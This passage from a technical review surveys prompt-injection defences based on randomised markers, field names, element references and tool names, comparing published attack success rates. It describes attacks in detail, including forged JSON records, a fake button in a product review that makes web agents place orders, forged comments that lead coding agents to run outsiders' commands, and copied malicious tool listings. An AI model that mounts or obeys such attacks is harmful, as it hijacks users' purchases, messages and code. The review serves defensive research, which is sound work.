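Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, tested an attacker who did try to fake the boundary. One of their comparison defences put random strings around the untrusted text. On Llama 3 8B, this made almost no difference to their strongest standard attack. On GPT-3.5, it reduced that attack's success from 61% to 29% when the goal was to make the model output a web address, but only from 70% to 63% when the goal was to make it answer a different question. They then assumed an attacker who knew about the defence but not the string, and made up a different random string as a false boundary. Against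 GPT-3.5, this attack succeeded 69%, 100% and 96% of the time for three different goals. The model usually treated the attacker's string as a real boundary even though it was wrong. In PPA's formula, these are all breaches without a correct guess, so a longer secret wouldn't have prevented them.

### Spotlighting

A better-known family of defences also marks untrusted text, but some versions change the text itself. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions at Microsoft in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, such as a caret. Encoding converts the text into another format that capable models can read, such as base64. In each case, the system prompt describes what the program has done.

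Hines and colleagues used 1,000 test documents containing variations on a simple attack that tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate from about 60%. In the summarising test, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero, although GPT-3.5 did much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text. The researchers advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the markers can include them in the planted text.

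All of these results come from fixed markers. Hines and colleagues also propose a random version of datamarking, in which the program draws a new marker of k characters before each call to the model. If each character is drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing the marker, or about 1 in 34 million for five characters from a set of 32. They also suggest putting the markers at random positions, since planted text without spaces would otherwise escape marking. They report no test of either idea. They did test different fixed symbols and found that the choice made little difference.

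*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of datamarking that inserts a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. Google found that it worked mainly by interrupting tokenisation, the step that divides text into the chunks a model processes, so the attack no longer looked much like an instruction to the model. A publicly known marker would break up the text in the same way.

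Later studies have mostly tested delimiting with fixed markers. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, wraps each tool's output in the same pair of angled quotation marks every time, following AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks. Its results therefore don't show how well random markers work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) includes a successful attack on spotlighting that reads like a routine office request. The attack contains no markers, so randomising them wouldn't have forced the attacker to guess anything.

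### Markers an attacker can't forge

A developer can also prevent forged markers without keeping anything secret. *StruQ* (2024) marks the parts of a prompt with reserved tokens, which exist in the model's vocabulary but which a user can't type. A filter also removes ordinary text that resembles a marker from incoming data. An attacker who knows the markers still can't supply one. This removes the 1/n term from PPA's formula as completely as an unguessable nonce would.

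Marking off untrusted text doesn't ensure that the model respects the boundary, so StruQ also trains the model to follow only instructions in the right place. *LTBD* (2026) makes the same point but leaves the model unchanged. It trains only the numerical representations of four special markers until the model treats the text between them as intended.

FATH also uses random tags, but ordinary code checks them. For each request, the program creates five tags. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text, and the other three label parts of the model's reply. A policy in the prompt tells the model to put its answer to the user inside one tag and any response to other instructions inside another. The program then returns only the text inside the tag for the user's answer. Because the program looks for an exact match, a wrong tag in the reply fails just as a wrong message identifier does.

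Wang and colleagues removed the tags and the policy in turn to see what each contributed. They used GPT-3.5 and an attacker who knew the scheme but not the current tags:

| Version | Attack success for three goals |
|---|---|
| Complete FATH | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Policy without random tags | 6%, 7%, 18% |
| Random tags without the policy | 34%, 38%, 56% |

The random tags helped, though the policy contributed more. This is better evidence that unpredictability helps than either PPA paper provides, because it comes from comparing results with and without the tags, against an attacker who tries to imitate them. The complete scheme made answers somewhat worse, with GPT-3.5's average quality score falling from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10.

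On the weaker Llama 3 8B, the same kind of attack got past the complete scheme 26% to 34% of the time. In the planted text, the attacker asked the model to put the attacker's answer in the section reserved for the user. The attacker didn't need to know that section's tag, because the tag was in the model's prompt.

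## Random field names and element identifiers

Separators show a model where an email begins and ends, but the sender's address and the untrusted body usually sit between the same two markers, so the separators don't show which parts the model can rely on. Choi and colleagues randomised the smaller labels inside, both field names and the references that web agents use for buttons and links. Random references stopped every attack unless the attacker had the right value. Random field names stopped nearly every attack on single questions even when the attacker had the right value, so secrecy can't explain that result. In a working agent, random field names prevented fewer than half of the attacks that had succeeded without them.

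### How planted data passes for trusted data

Choi and colleagues call the attack agent data injection. They divide what the model reads into instructions, I, trusted data, D_T, and untrusted data, D_U. Trusted data includes the record of which tools have already run, as well as details such as the sender's address. The attacker adds some text, D_A, to the untrusted part. The attack works if the model then responds almost as if that text had been in the trusted part:

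LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

In the more familiar kind of prompt injection, the model treats D_A as part of I and carries out the attacker's orders. Many defences train or prompt the model not to follow orders it finds in data, but they do little here because the planted text needn't contain orders. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes a way to build prompt injection tests from ordinary agent tasks, similarly notes that separating instructions from data doesn't establish whether a value in the data is the right one to act on.

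In the email assistant's case, a stranger's email might contain text laid out like a second email, with the landlord's address in the sender field. The mail program stores this as the body of one email, but the model may read it as two emails and report that the landlord has replied.

The planted text has to look like part of the record, though it needn't match the real format exactly. Many tools return their results in JSON, a text format that puts names and values in quotation marks and groups them with curly brackets. When outside text contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front. A conventional program then treats the mark as part of the text rather than the end of the field. Language models often fail to make this distinction. With escaped quotation marks, 41.8% of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded. Choi and colleagues tried four other imitations,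 some using symbols that have no special meaning in JSON, and the success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3%.

The completeness of a planted record affected the attack's success more than its punctuation did. Across six models, planted fields that didn't form a complete record succeeded 11.8% to 20.0% of the time, compared with 31.3% to 43.3% for a complete false record.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text in a tool's result could pass for a message from the user. Real messages start with reserved tokens, as in StruQ, so any imitation is inexact. GPT-5.4 still carried out the attacker's task in 47.8% of trials when the request was in planted text, compared with 49.8% when it came from the user. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 29.7% and 28.6%. When the tool escaped quotation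 marks and line breaks in JSON, planted requests still worked about 83% as often as the user's.

Edelman and colleagues trace this to training. In ordinary conversations, a message's style, layout and real markers all indicate the same author, so a model can do well by relying on any of them. When they trained a small model to resist text that merely sounded like a user, it switched to relying on layout and did not learn to distinguish real markers from imitations. A nonce therefore gives a model one more clue about where text came from, but the model may still give weight to the others.

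### Element references on web pages

A web agent's program usually reduces a page's code to a list of buttons, links and pieces of text before passing it to the model. The program gives each item a reference and keeps a private map from references to real elements. If the model outputs a command to click element 7, the program looks up 7 in the map and clicks whatever element it finds there.

Choi and colleagues found that three agents, Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could work out any button's number in advance. In the demonstration, the attacker posted a product review containing a fake entry for a harmless button, with the number of the button that buys the product. When a user asked the agent to summarise the reviews, the model tried to click the harmless button to read more, and the agent placed an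 order.

The lookup worked correctly throughout because the planted number was valid. Asking the user for approval didn't help much either, because Claude in Chrome's confirmation message didn't identify the element the agent was about to click. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post about the work, Choi reports that the attack still succeeded with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than those in the paper.

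The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, which gives each element a random reference at run time. The paper's example has eight characters that appear to be hexadecimal, which would allow about 4.3 billion values. An attacker can still plant a convincing false button, but can't link it to the one that buys the product. Atlas also differs from the other agents in other ways, so its resistance only suggests that random references stopped the attack. The same team also compared random and sequential references directly.

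### Six models and 157 cases

The comparison used 157 cases covering seven kinds of tool result. Six kinds were in JSON (calendar events, cloud files, emails, GitHub issues, GitHub comments and reviews of academic papers) and made up 112 cases. The other 45 were web pages. Some questions were about a single value, such as the author of the first comment, and others were about the whole result, such as the number of events it contained.

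Choi and colleagues used six-character nonces. In JSON, the program added the nonce to the end of every field name, and an extra instruction directed the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. On web pages, nonces replaced the sequential numbers. The team tested three types of attack: those that ignored the nonce, those that guessed it wrongly and those that used the correct value. In this table, "nonce unknown" gives the higher of the success rates for the first two types.

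| Model | JSON, no defence | JSON, nonce unknown | JSON, correct nonce | Web, no defence | Web, nonce unknown | Web, correct nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
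| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0% | 3.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

The JSON percentages are consistent with 67 attacks per model, so 3.0% would be two attacks and 1.5% would be one. Differences among the small percentages therefore mean very little.

Random references did not affect the models' accuracy on web pages when there was no attack. Random field names changed accuracy by less than a percentage point for the OpenAI and Google models, but Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 83.9% to 78.6%. Whether legitimate work still succeeds (premise 4 of the argument for randomisation) evidently depends on the model as well as the names.

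The team also tried deleting quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text, a defence that needs no secret. On JSON, this worked about as well as the nonces, with attack success between 0% and 3.0%. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because genuine text also contains these characters, for example in web links and file paths.

### Why a correct guess helped only on web pages

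The JSON result shows that the combination of new names and an instruction about them works. Choi and colleagues take it as confirmation that randomisation works for formats with named fields, but attackers who had the correct suffix did no better than those who didn't, so keeping it secret added nothing measurable. The formula for randomised separators in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* assumes that a correct guess always succeeds, but here it succeeded at most 3.0% of the time.

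The team didn't test the parts of the defence separately, so what follows is inference. The extra instruction probably caused much of the fall in attack success with JSON. It makes the model check which fields really belong to the record. A planted record with the right suffix is still inside another field's value, with a backslash before each quotation mark, and a model that looks closely enough to check suffixes may notice that too. If so, a fixed, publicly known suffix would have worked about as well against these attacks, provided the instruction came with it. Experiments on separators also suggest this, since the wording around a marker often mattered more than its randomness.

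Two further runs would help settle the question. One would keep the instruction's warning about planted records but leave the field names unchanged, and the other would add suffixes without any instruction. If the warning alone stopped most of the attacks, the nonce would add little protection in JSON.

On web pages, the defence seems to have depended almost entirely on secrecy. The agents studied don't escape the punctuation in their page summaries, so a planted button can look exactly like a genuine entry. The paper also describes no added instruction for web pages. The attacker lacks only the reference, but the attack can't reach the right button without it. If the nonces used lower-case letters and digits, as in the paper's example, there were 36⁶ possible values, or about 2.2 billion. An attacker with one try per page would almost never guess correctly.

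The web result is better evidence for randomisation than the JSON result, even though a correct guess defeats the web defence but not the JSON one. Attacks on the web defence succeed only when the attacker has the secret, as the theory predicts.

The table also shows that, for four of the six models, an attacker with the correct nonce succeeded more often than one attacking a page with ordinary numbers. Success against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 73.3%, and against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60.0% to 93.3%. Choi and colleagues don't discuss this result. Perhaps a long random reference that matches a real element makes the false entry more convincing than a small number would. The figures suggest that a leaked reference could leave some agents more exposed than ordinary numbers would.

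### From single questions to a working agent

In the second test, nonces on field names cut attack success from 49.1% to 28.7% against a complete agent running GPT-5.2. Choi and colleagues took 96 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, covering email and files, Slack, banking and travel, and added the 108 attacks that planted false records. Only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 existing attacks, which plant instructions, succeeded against the same agent without nonces. Those attacks were fixed, however, and Edelman and colleagues had far more success with planted instructions against the newer GPT-5.4 by imitating the user's messages.

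With the nonces, the agent completed only three fewer ordinary tasks, but the protection was much weaker than in the test on single questions, where the attack success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 41.8% to 3.0% or less.

Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a total. They worked because the agent never had to choose between two values for the same field. By contrast, an attack that forges a sender's address works only if the model accepts the planted address as the value of the sender field, and only the real field has the correct suffix.

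Strictly, the agent should also have rejected the false payment, because its field names were wrong. A conventional program would not have counted it, because a JSON parser would treat the planted text as part of another payment's description. The model instead calculated from its own reading of the text, in which the false payment looked like the others.

It isn't clear why lists caused so much more trouble here. The 157 cases included some questions about whole lists, but the published results combine these with questions about single values, which could hide poor performance on lists. A working agent also has to keep track of a longer context and several steps, which may make the model less likely to check suffixes. Either explanation would make the single-question results a poor guide to how well random field names protect a real product.

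Some data has no field names to randomise. GitHub's command-line tool can return the comments on a software problem as JSON or as plain text, and in plain text only line breaks and bold type separate one comment from the next. Choi and colleagues forged a comment from a project's maintainer and got three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, to run a command that an outsider had written. In another attack, they included a false record of an earlier tool call with a proposed code change. The record appeared to show that the agent had already fetched the code and that it was harmless, and the same three agents merged the change without looking at the real code. Choi and colleagues therefore limit their claim for randomisation to formats with named fields or identifiers, and exclude formats such as Markdown.

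### Defences without a secret

The same 108 attacks allow a rough comparison with defences that have no hidden value to guess or leak. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to recognise prompt injection, detected none of them. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request did little better, because the actions generally did match. Two other defences, Progent and CaMeL, put ordinary code between the model and its tools.

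*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of permission rules. Each rule names a tool and the inputs it may receive. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only if it goes to Alice. Code checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that reasons exactly about logical conditions, then checks whether a change would permit anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, which developers can assign to a person or automate.

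In Shi and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the system approved every change automatically. Such attacks usually need a tool call that the user's task doesn't. False data is harder to stop with permissions, because the agent makes a call that the task does require and gets a detail wrong. If the user wants to reply to the landlord, the rules have to allow a reply, and they block a false address only if they already specify the right one. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent reports to its user. It reduced the success of the false records to 22.2% (24 of 108 attacks). With random field names, 31 succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

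CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, it works in four steps:

1. One model sees the user's request, but not the emails or web pages, and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
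4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of security policies.

The first two steps prevent planted text from changing the plan, but the second model can still extract a false value. With only that separation, 25.0% of the attacks in Choi and colleagues' test succeeded. Turning on the tags in CaMeL's normal mode only reduced this to 23.1%. The team found that the software dropped the tags when the second model extracted a value, and reported this as a bug.

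CaMeL's strict mode, which stopped every attack, also tags values according to the conditions that led to them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) illustrates why this matters with a program that sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on an answer drawn from private notes. Both numbers are harmless constants, so they pass a check on where they came from, but which one the outsider receives reveals something about the notes. Strict mode aims to prevent this leak by making the number inherit the answer's tags.

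| Defence | What it relies on | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | The model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Nonces on field names | A hidden value, and a model that checks it | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | Rules about permitted tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Tracking the origin of every value | 0% | 36.5% |

No attacks succeeded in strict mode, but the agent completed only 35 of the 96 ordinary tasks, compared with 83 when it had no added defence. An agent that can't finish its work may also stop before it meets the attack. *MetaPI* recorded no successful attacks on CaMeL either, but many of the runs never reached the planted text. Some of the attacks in strict mode may have failed for the same reason.

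Better models might reduce the loss. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to teams of agents and tested it with five models. The loss of usefulness tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest. But they ran CaMeL without security policies, so their result is weak evidence about strict mode, where the policies and extra tags block much of the work.

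*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) proposes INTACT, a defence for web agents that judges each element of a page in a separate call to the model. The text of a fake review can then affect the decision about that review, but not the one about the button that buys the product. INTACT also asks the user before acting on any third-party element. It addresses the same misdirected clicks as random references do and has no secret to leak, but a page with hundreds of elements would need hundreds of calls.

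Random field names look better beside these other defences than their 28.7% might suggest. They gave roughly the same protection as Progent without needing a second model to write and revise rules, and they let the agent complete far more ordinary work than strict tracking did. However, a developer who can't tolerate a forged payment or sender would need more protection than a random suffix provides.

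### What an attacker can learn from a local copy

Evidence from real products supports the assumption that attackers know an agent's data format. Choi and colleagues list 13 cases in which they recovered a real product's format, and they had to get the model to reveal it in only five. They reverse-engineered Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Atlas, while the coding agents displayed the layout of GitHub comments in their output.

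With sequential numbering, a local copy gives the attacker everything, because the victim's agent numbers the same page in the same way.

An attacker who runs a local copy of an agent with random references can learn how long they are, which characters they use and where they appear, but not which values another user's agent will draw. The team had worked out Atlas's format and still couldn't predict the reference it needed. The references are only unpredictable if each agent draws its values independently. If the program calculated them from the page's address or contents, every copy would produce the same ones, and an attacker could predict them as easily as 1, 2 and 3, however random they looked.

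The nonce also leaves the rest of the format exposed. An attacker with a local copy can learn what a payment record looks like and that the agent adds up payments by reading through them. The attacks that still worked in the agent test needed only this information.

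## Random tool names

The published evidence suggests that planted instructions rarely need to name a tool, and the model makes the call using the current names. This weakens the apparent advantage of randomising tool names over field names, which is that ordinary code looks up tool names, so a call to an old one fails. Names matter more when the attacker offers the agent a tool of their own, but even then checking who supplied the tool protects better than hiding names.

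### Naming a tool or stating a goal

A planted instruction can name the tool to call, or it can state only what the attacker wants, such as having a security code sent to an outside address. If it states only a goal, the agent handles it in the same way as a request from its user:

1. The model reads the goal in the email.
2. It compares the goal with the tool descriptions in its context and finds a tool that sends messages.
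3. It writes a call using whatever name that tool has at the moment.
4. The program translates the name back and runs the real tool.

Random names change only the string in step 3, because the descriptions have to stay informative. So random names can only affect instructions that name a tool.

Even then, the protection isn't certain, because the model can treat send_email as a description and not just a string, as the program does. If it finds no tool with that name, it may pick the one that sends email. The attack fails only if the model copies the old name literally or calls no tool.

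The attacks in *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), mostly state goals as ordinary instructions. The software also stores the tool calls that would achieve each goal, so researchers can build attacks that name the tools.

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, came closest to testing whether such attacks depend on names. They ran AgentDojo on GPT-4o mini and changed the name and description of the tool that the attacker wanted the agent to misuse. They kept the planted text the same, so it had been written without knowledge of the new name. Attack success barely changed, falling by 0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.65 points to a rise of 2.51).

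However, the new wording made ordinary tools sound dangerous, which should have discouraged the model from using them if it had any effect. A random string carries no such warning, so it probably wouldn't protect better.

 

Two other sets of tests in the same study show that names can influence an agent for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Agent Security Bench offers the agent a malicious tool, often with a name that describes the harm, such as DNSPoisoning. When Karamchandani and colleagues substituted neutral names such as DNSConfiguration, attack success rose by 11.67 points on GPT-5 mini and 13.21 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also updated the tool's name in the benchmark's planted text, so the attacker always had the right name. Attacks succeeded more often because the agents no longer had a warning in the tool's name.

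In MCPTox, the attacker's instruction sits in the description of a tool with a harmless name. Giving the tool an alarming name lowered attack success on GPT-5 mini by 11 points, but a different harmless name of the same length and style lowered it by 8.54 points. So a new name can change how often an attack works even when it gives no hint of danger, and a defender can't assume that it will make attacks less successful. For example, replacing delete_account with a random string also removes a clue that the tool is risky.

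No published study seems to have given tools new random names each session and then tested planted instructions against them. A fair test would run two versions of each attack, one that names the tool and one that states only the goal, against both ordinary and random names. On the evidence so far, random names should make little difference to attacks that state only the goal.

### What side information is worth

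Debenedetti and colleagues did test how much attackers gain from knowing two other names, the model's and the user's. Their standard attack addresses the model and claims to come from the user, so they varied what it called each. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and the full benchmark has 629 combinations of user task and attacker goal.

| What the planted text called the model and the user | Attack success |
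|---|---|
| Neither by name | 45.8% |
| The user by the right name | 46.1% |
| The model by the right name | 44.8% |
| Both by the right name | 47.7% |
| The user by a wrong name | 23.2% |
| The model by a wrong name | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 points to the attack's success rate, or about 12 cases out of 629, which could easily be chance. A wrong name roughly halved the success rate. Randomising names can therefore hinder an attacker who relies on names learned earlier, but an attacker who isn't sure of a name can leave it out and lose almost nothing.

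This result is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is an old model and the names belonged to people and models rather than tools. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison. Correct names again helped only a little, raising attack success by 4.1%. Wrong names lowered it only slightly, whereas in the earlier test they had lowered it sharply.

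Removing tools protects an agent much more than hiding information about them. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that makes the model choose the tools it needs for the user's task before it reads any outside material. An assistant asked only to summarise emails then has a tool for reading them but none for sending them, so a planted request to forward one can't succeed. The filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. It doesn't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases, or when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need.

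### When the attacker supplies the tool

An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol can call tools from several servers, one of which may belong to an attacker. Unlike an attacker who plants text in an email, this attacker writes a tool's name, description, schema and code, and succeeds if the model chooses that tool over the genuine one. The genuine tool's name could therefore have a large effect on whether the attack succeeds.

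In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how much each part of a tool's listing affects that choice. Their genuine tool fetched a dataset and stored it. The attacker's tool had either the genuine tool's name or an unrelated one, and its schema either accepted the same inputs or didn't. Its description was unrelated, copied from the genuine tool, or written for the same task with added claims of official approval. They ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times on each of five models. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's tool in six of these combinations.

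| Name | Description | Schema | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Unrelated | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Same | Unrelated | Compatible | 0% | 28% | 60% | 12% | 40% |
| Same | Copied | Incompatible | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same | Copied | Compatible | 6% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated | Copied | Compatible | 0% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
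| Unrelated | Same task, with claims of approval | Compatible | 0% | 50% | 42% | 4% | 20% |

Copying only the tool's name had almost no effect. When the attacker copied both the name and the description, a compatible schema raised the average rate at which the five models chose the attacker's tool from zero to 78%. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely chose it in that case, but only because it asked the user what to do in 94% of runs, not because it had worked out which tool was genuine.

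The fourth and fifth rows appear to strongly support random names. When the attacker copied everything except the name, average success fell from 78% to about 4%, and an attacker can't copy a name that the defender picks at random for each session.

But the genuine tool in this experiment kept its descriptive name, data_fetch_and_store, which matched the user's request, while the attacker's tool had a name from an unrelated subject. Randomisation would remove that advantage. If the program renamed every tool, both tools would have meaningless names and identical descriptions and schemas, so the model would have little basis for choosing between them. If the program renamed only trusted tools, the attacker's tool might be the only one with a name that fitted the request. Anbiaee and colleagues left the genuine tool unchanged throughout, so their results don't cover either arrangement.

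In the last row, claims of approval partly made up for the wrong name, which is a further problem. In a follow-up with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4 chose this kind of tool 25% of the time on average, compared with 4% in the main test. The rate varied by name, from zero to a substantial share. A random draw of names could therefore leave some sessions more exposed than others.

Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to a verified provider, for example with signed tool lists that the program checks. The tool's name can then be public and permanent, because copying it doesn't let an attacker pass as the provider.

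Attackers who supply tools gain from knowing about the agent. In *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote listings for a malicious tool, and the attackers kept and revised the ones an agent chose most often. Mo and colleagues compared attackers who knew the agent's field of work and tools with attackers who knew neither.

| Model | Attack success, field and tools known | Attack success, neither known |
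|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

These gaps are far larger than the 1.9 points in AgentDojo, but random names would hide only part of what the better-informed attackers knew. Someone targeting an investment assistant can guess that it manages portfolios without knowing that one of its tools is called portfolio_manager. The gap also closed when the attackers combined the attractive listing with an explicit instruction to use the tool. With both, attackers who knew nothing about the field or the tools succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four models.

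### Disguising names in tools and code

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* tested disguised tool names against an attacker who can tamper with the tool list. For each of 172 requests, four small, open models had to pick the right tool from several and fill in its inputs. The models received each tool's code as well as its description, as might happen in a company that hosts its own tools.

The attacker added a malicious tool with a bland name and tried to get the model to call it. In renaming tool poisoning, the attack that the defence was meant to stop, the attacker also altered the genuine tools. Text in each description directed the model to a particular variable in the code, which held a further instruction. The added tool doesn't copy a real one, so this is not quite imitation. With an injected email, by contrast, the attacker can't edit the tool list and has to misuse a genuine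 tool.

The defence, tool obfuscation, replaces the names of tools and of the functions and variables in their code, and keeps a record for translating the new names back. The paper compared it with description rewriting, in which a second model reads each tool's code and writes a new description to replace the original.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Obfuscation | Rewriting | Accuracy without attack: no defence | Obfuscation | Rewriting |
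|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 35% | 0% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 3% | 0% | 66% | 48% | 55% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78% | 80% | 80% |

Only Qwen3 8B was vulnerable enough for the defence to make a visible difference, so the evidence for obfuscation comes from one small model. Its accuracy under attack rose from 24% to 58% with the defence. Obfuscation probably helped because the attack relied on the description directing the model to a variable by name, and changing the name broke that link.

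A simpler attack, which put the whole instruction in the descriptions, had no such link to break. Obfuscation barely changed its success rate on Qwen3 8B, from 95% to 94%. The rate fell from 51% to 19% on Granite 3.3 but rose from 12% to 28% on Granite 3.2 and from 23% to 38% on Llama 3.2. When a tool's name is uninformative, models may rely more on its description, which the attacker had poisoned. That would explain the two increases but not the fall on Granite 3.3.

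Description rewriting stopped both attacks on all four models because it removed the attacker's text. Rewriting requires the tool's code, which a user's program usually won't have if the tool runs on someone else's server. Neither defence did much to stop hostile instructions in the request itself, which succeeded on Qwen3 8B 94% of the time with no defence, 87% with obfuscation and 94% with rewriting.

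The same paper tested a third defence, in which ordinary code adds a tag, calculated from a secret key, to each genuine tool's name and checks the tag before running any tool the model calls. This caught every attempt to call the malicious tool. It also wrongly rejected 1% to 3% of legitimate calls on three of the models, and 50% on Llama 3.2, which couldn't copy the tags accurately.

The protection comes from the exact check, as it does with random element references on web pages. But a program that keeps its own list of approved tools could reject an added tool without any secret. Neither the tags nor the list would stop a planted email from getting the agent to call a genuine tool, since that tool has a valid tag and is on the list.

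### How well agents work with opaque names

Tests of premise 4, that legitimate work still succeeds, suggest that how much opaque names hurt performance depends mainly on the tool descriptions. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names of functions and their inputs with uninformative ones, such as func_1 and func_2 for the functions, then gave agents questions to answer from databases.

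Performance fell by about 3% on one collection of 1,250 tools, where each question needed a single call and each tool had an informative description. On two other collections, the agent had to combine several tools that were more generic, and the share of tasks it completed fell to nearly zero. Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the generic tools' descriptions, which were harder to interpret.

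The collapse is smaller than it sounds, because the best agents had completed only 15% and 17% of the tasks in those two collections with ordinary names, compared with 50% in the first. All four models date from 2024, and current models would probably cope better. Renaming the inputs may also have caused part of the loss, and a defender could leave those names unchanged.

Ordinary names cause mistakes too. *Hammer* (2024) found that models sometimes choose a tool because its name resembles one from their training, even though its description gives a different function. It proposes masking names during training to fix this, which might also reduce the drawbacks of opaque names.

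Karamchandani and colleagues got a less favourable result on AgentDojo. Benign utility fell by 5.36 points on tasks that needed the renamed tool, while attack success hardly changed. The alarming wording of the new names probably explains some of the loss, and a random string might do less damage.

A model can't read thousands of tool listings at once, so with large collections a search program first picks out a few that seem relevant. Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index*, compared ways of doing this on StableToolBench, a collection of 3,180 tools. When the right tool had no record of past use, one search method found it more often than another, by 10.14 percentage points with ordinary names and 10.97 points with opaque ones. On the other tools, the method had no clear lead with opaque names. The method's advantage with unused tools therefore didn't depend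 on names, but both methods could have become less accurate by a similar amount when the names were opaque. The test didn't involve a language model, so it didn't measure whether an agent would have used the tools correctly.

In the same experiment, Chakraborty also had to hide the tool names properly by masking 3,220 mentions of them in the tools' documentation, or about one per tool. A defender who changes only the name field would leave many old names in the descriptions, where the model could read them and perhaps try to use them.

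### Permissions, logs and caches

Other parts of an agent's software may also refer to tools by name. Suppose the email assistant has a list of tools it may use and a second list of tools that need the user's approval. If the program checks a random name against either list, it finds no match. With the first list, it then refuses the call, so the assistant stops working and somebody notices. With the second, it may let the call go ahead without approval.

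*Does obfuscation break AI agent tool permissions?*, published by JavaScript Obfuscator, a company that sells software for disguising code, reports failures of this kind. The test used a sample customer-support agent and renamed the settings that held its permission and approval lists, rather than the tools. When the agent's framework couldn't find the list of permitted tools, it allowed all of them, and a tool that exported every customer record ran. When it couldn't find the approval list, the agent issued a refund without asking anyone. In another test, renaming fields in the audit log meant that the log no longer showed who had taken each action. This is a vendor's demonstration on one sample program with permissive defaults, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

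A developer can avoid most of these problems by translating the random name back to the permanent one as soon as the model writes a call. Permission checks, logs and stored results can then use the permanent name. The log should also record the random name, or an investigator won't be able to match the model's transcript to the logged actions.

Translation doesn't restore the reuse of earlier computation, because the new names must still appear in the tool listings, which usually come near the start of the prompt. If names change in the middle of a session, the model's earlier calls also remain in the context under names that no longer work, and the model may copy those calls.

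## Random file layouts and hidden file types

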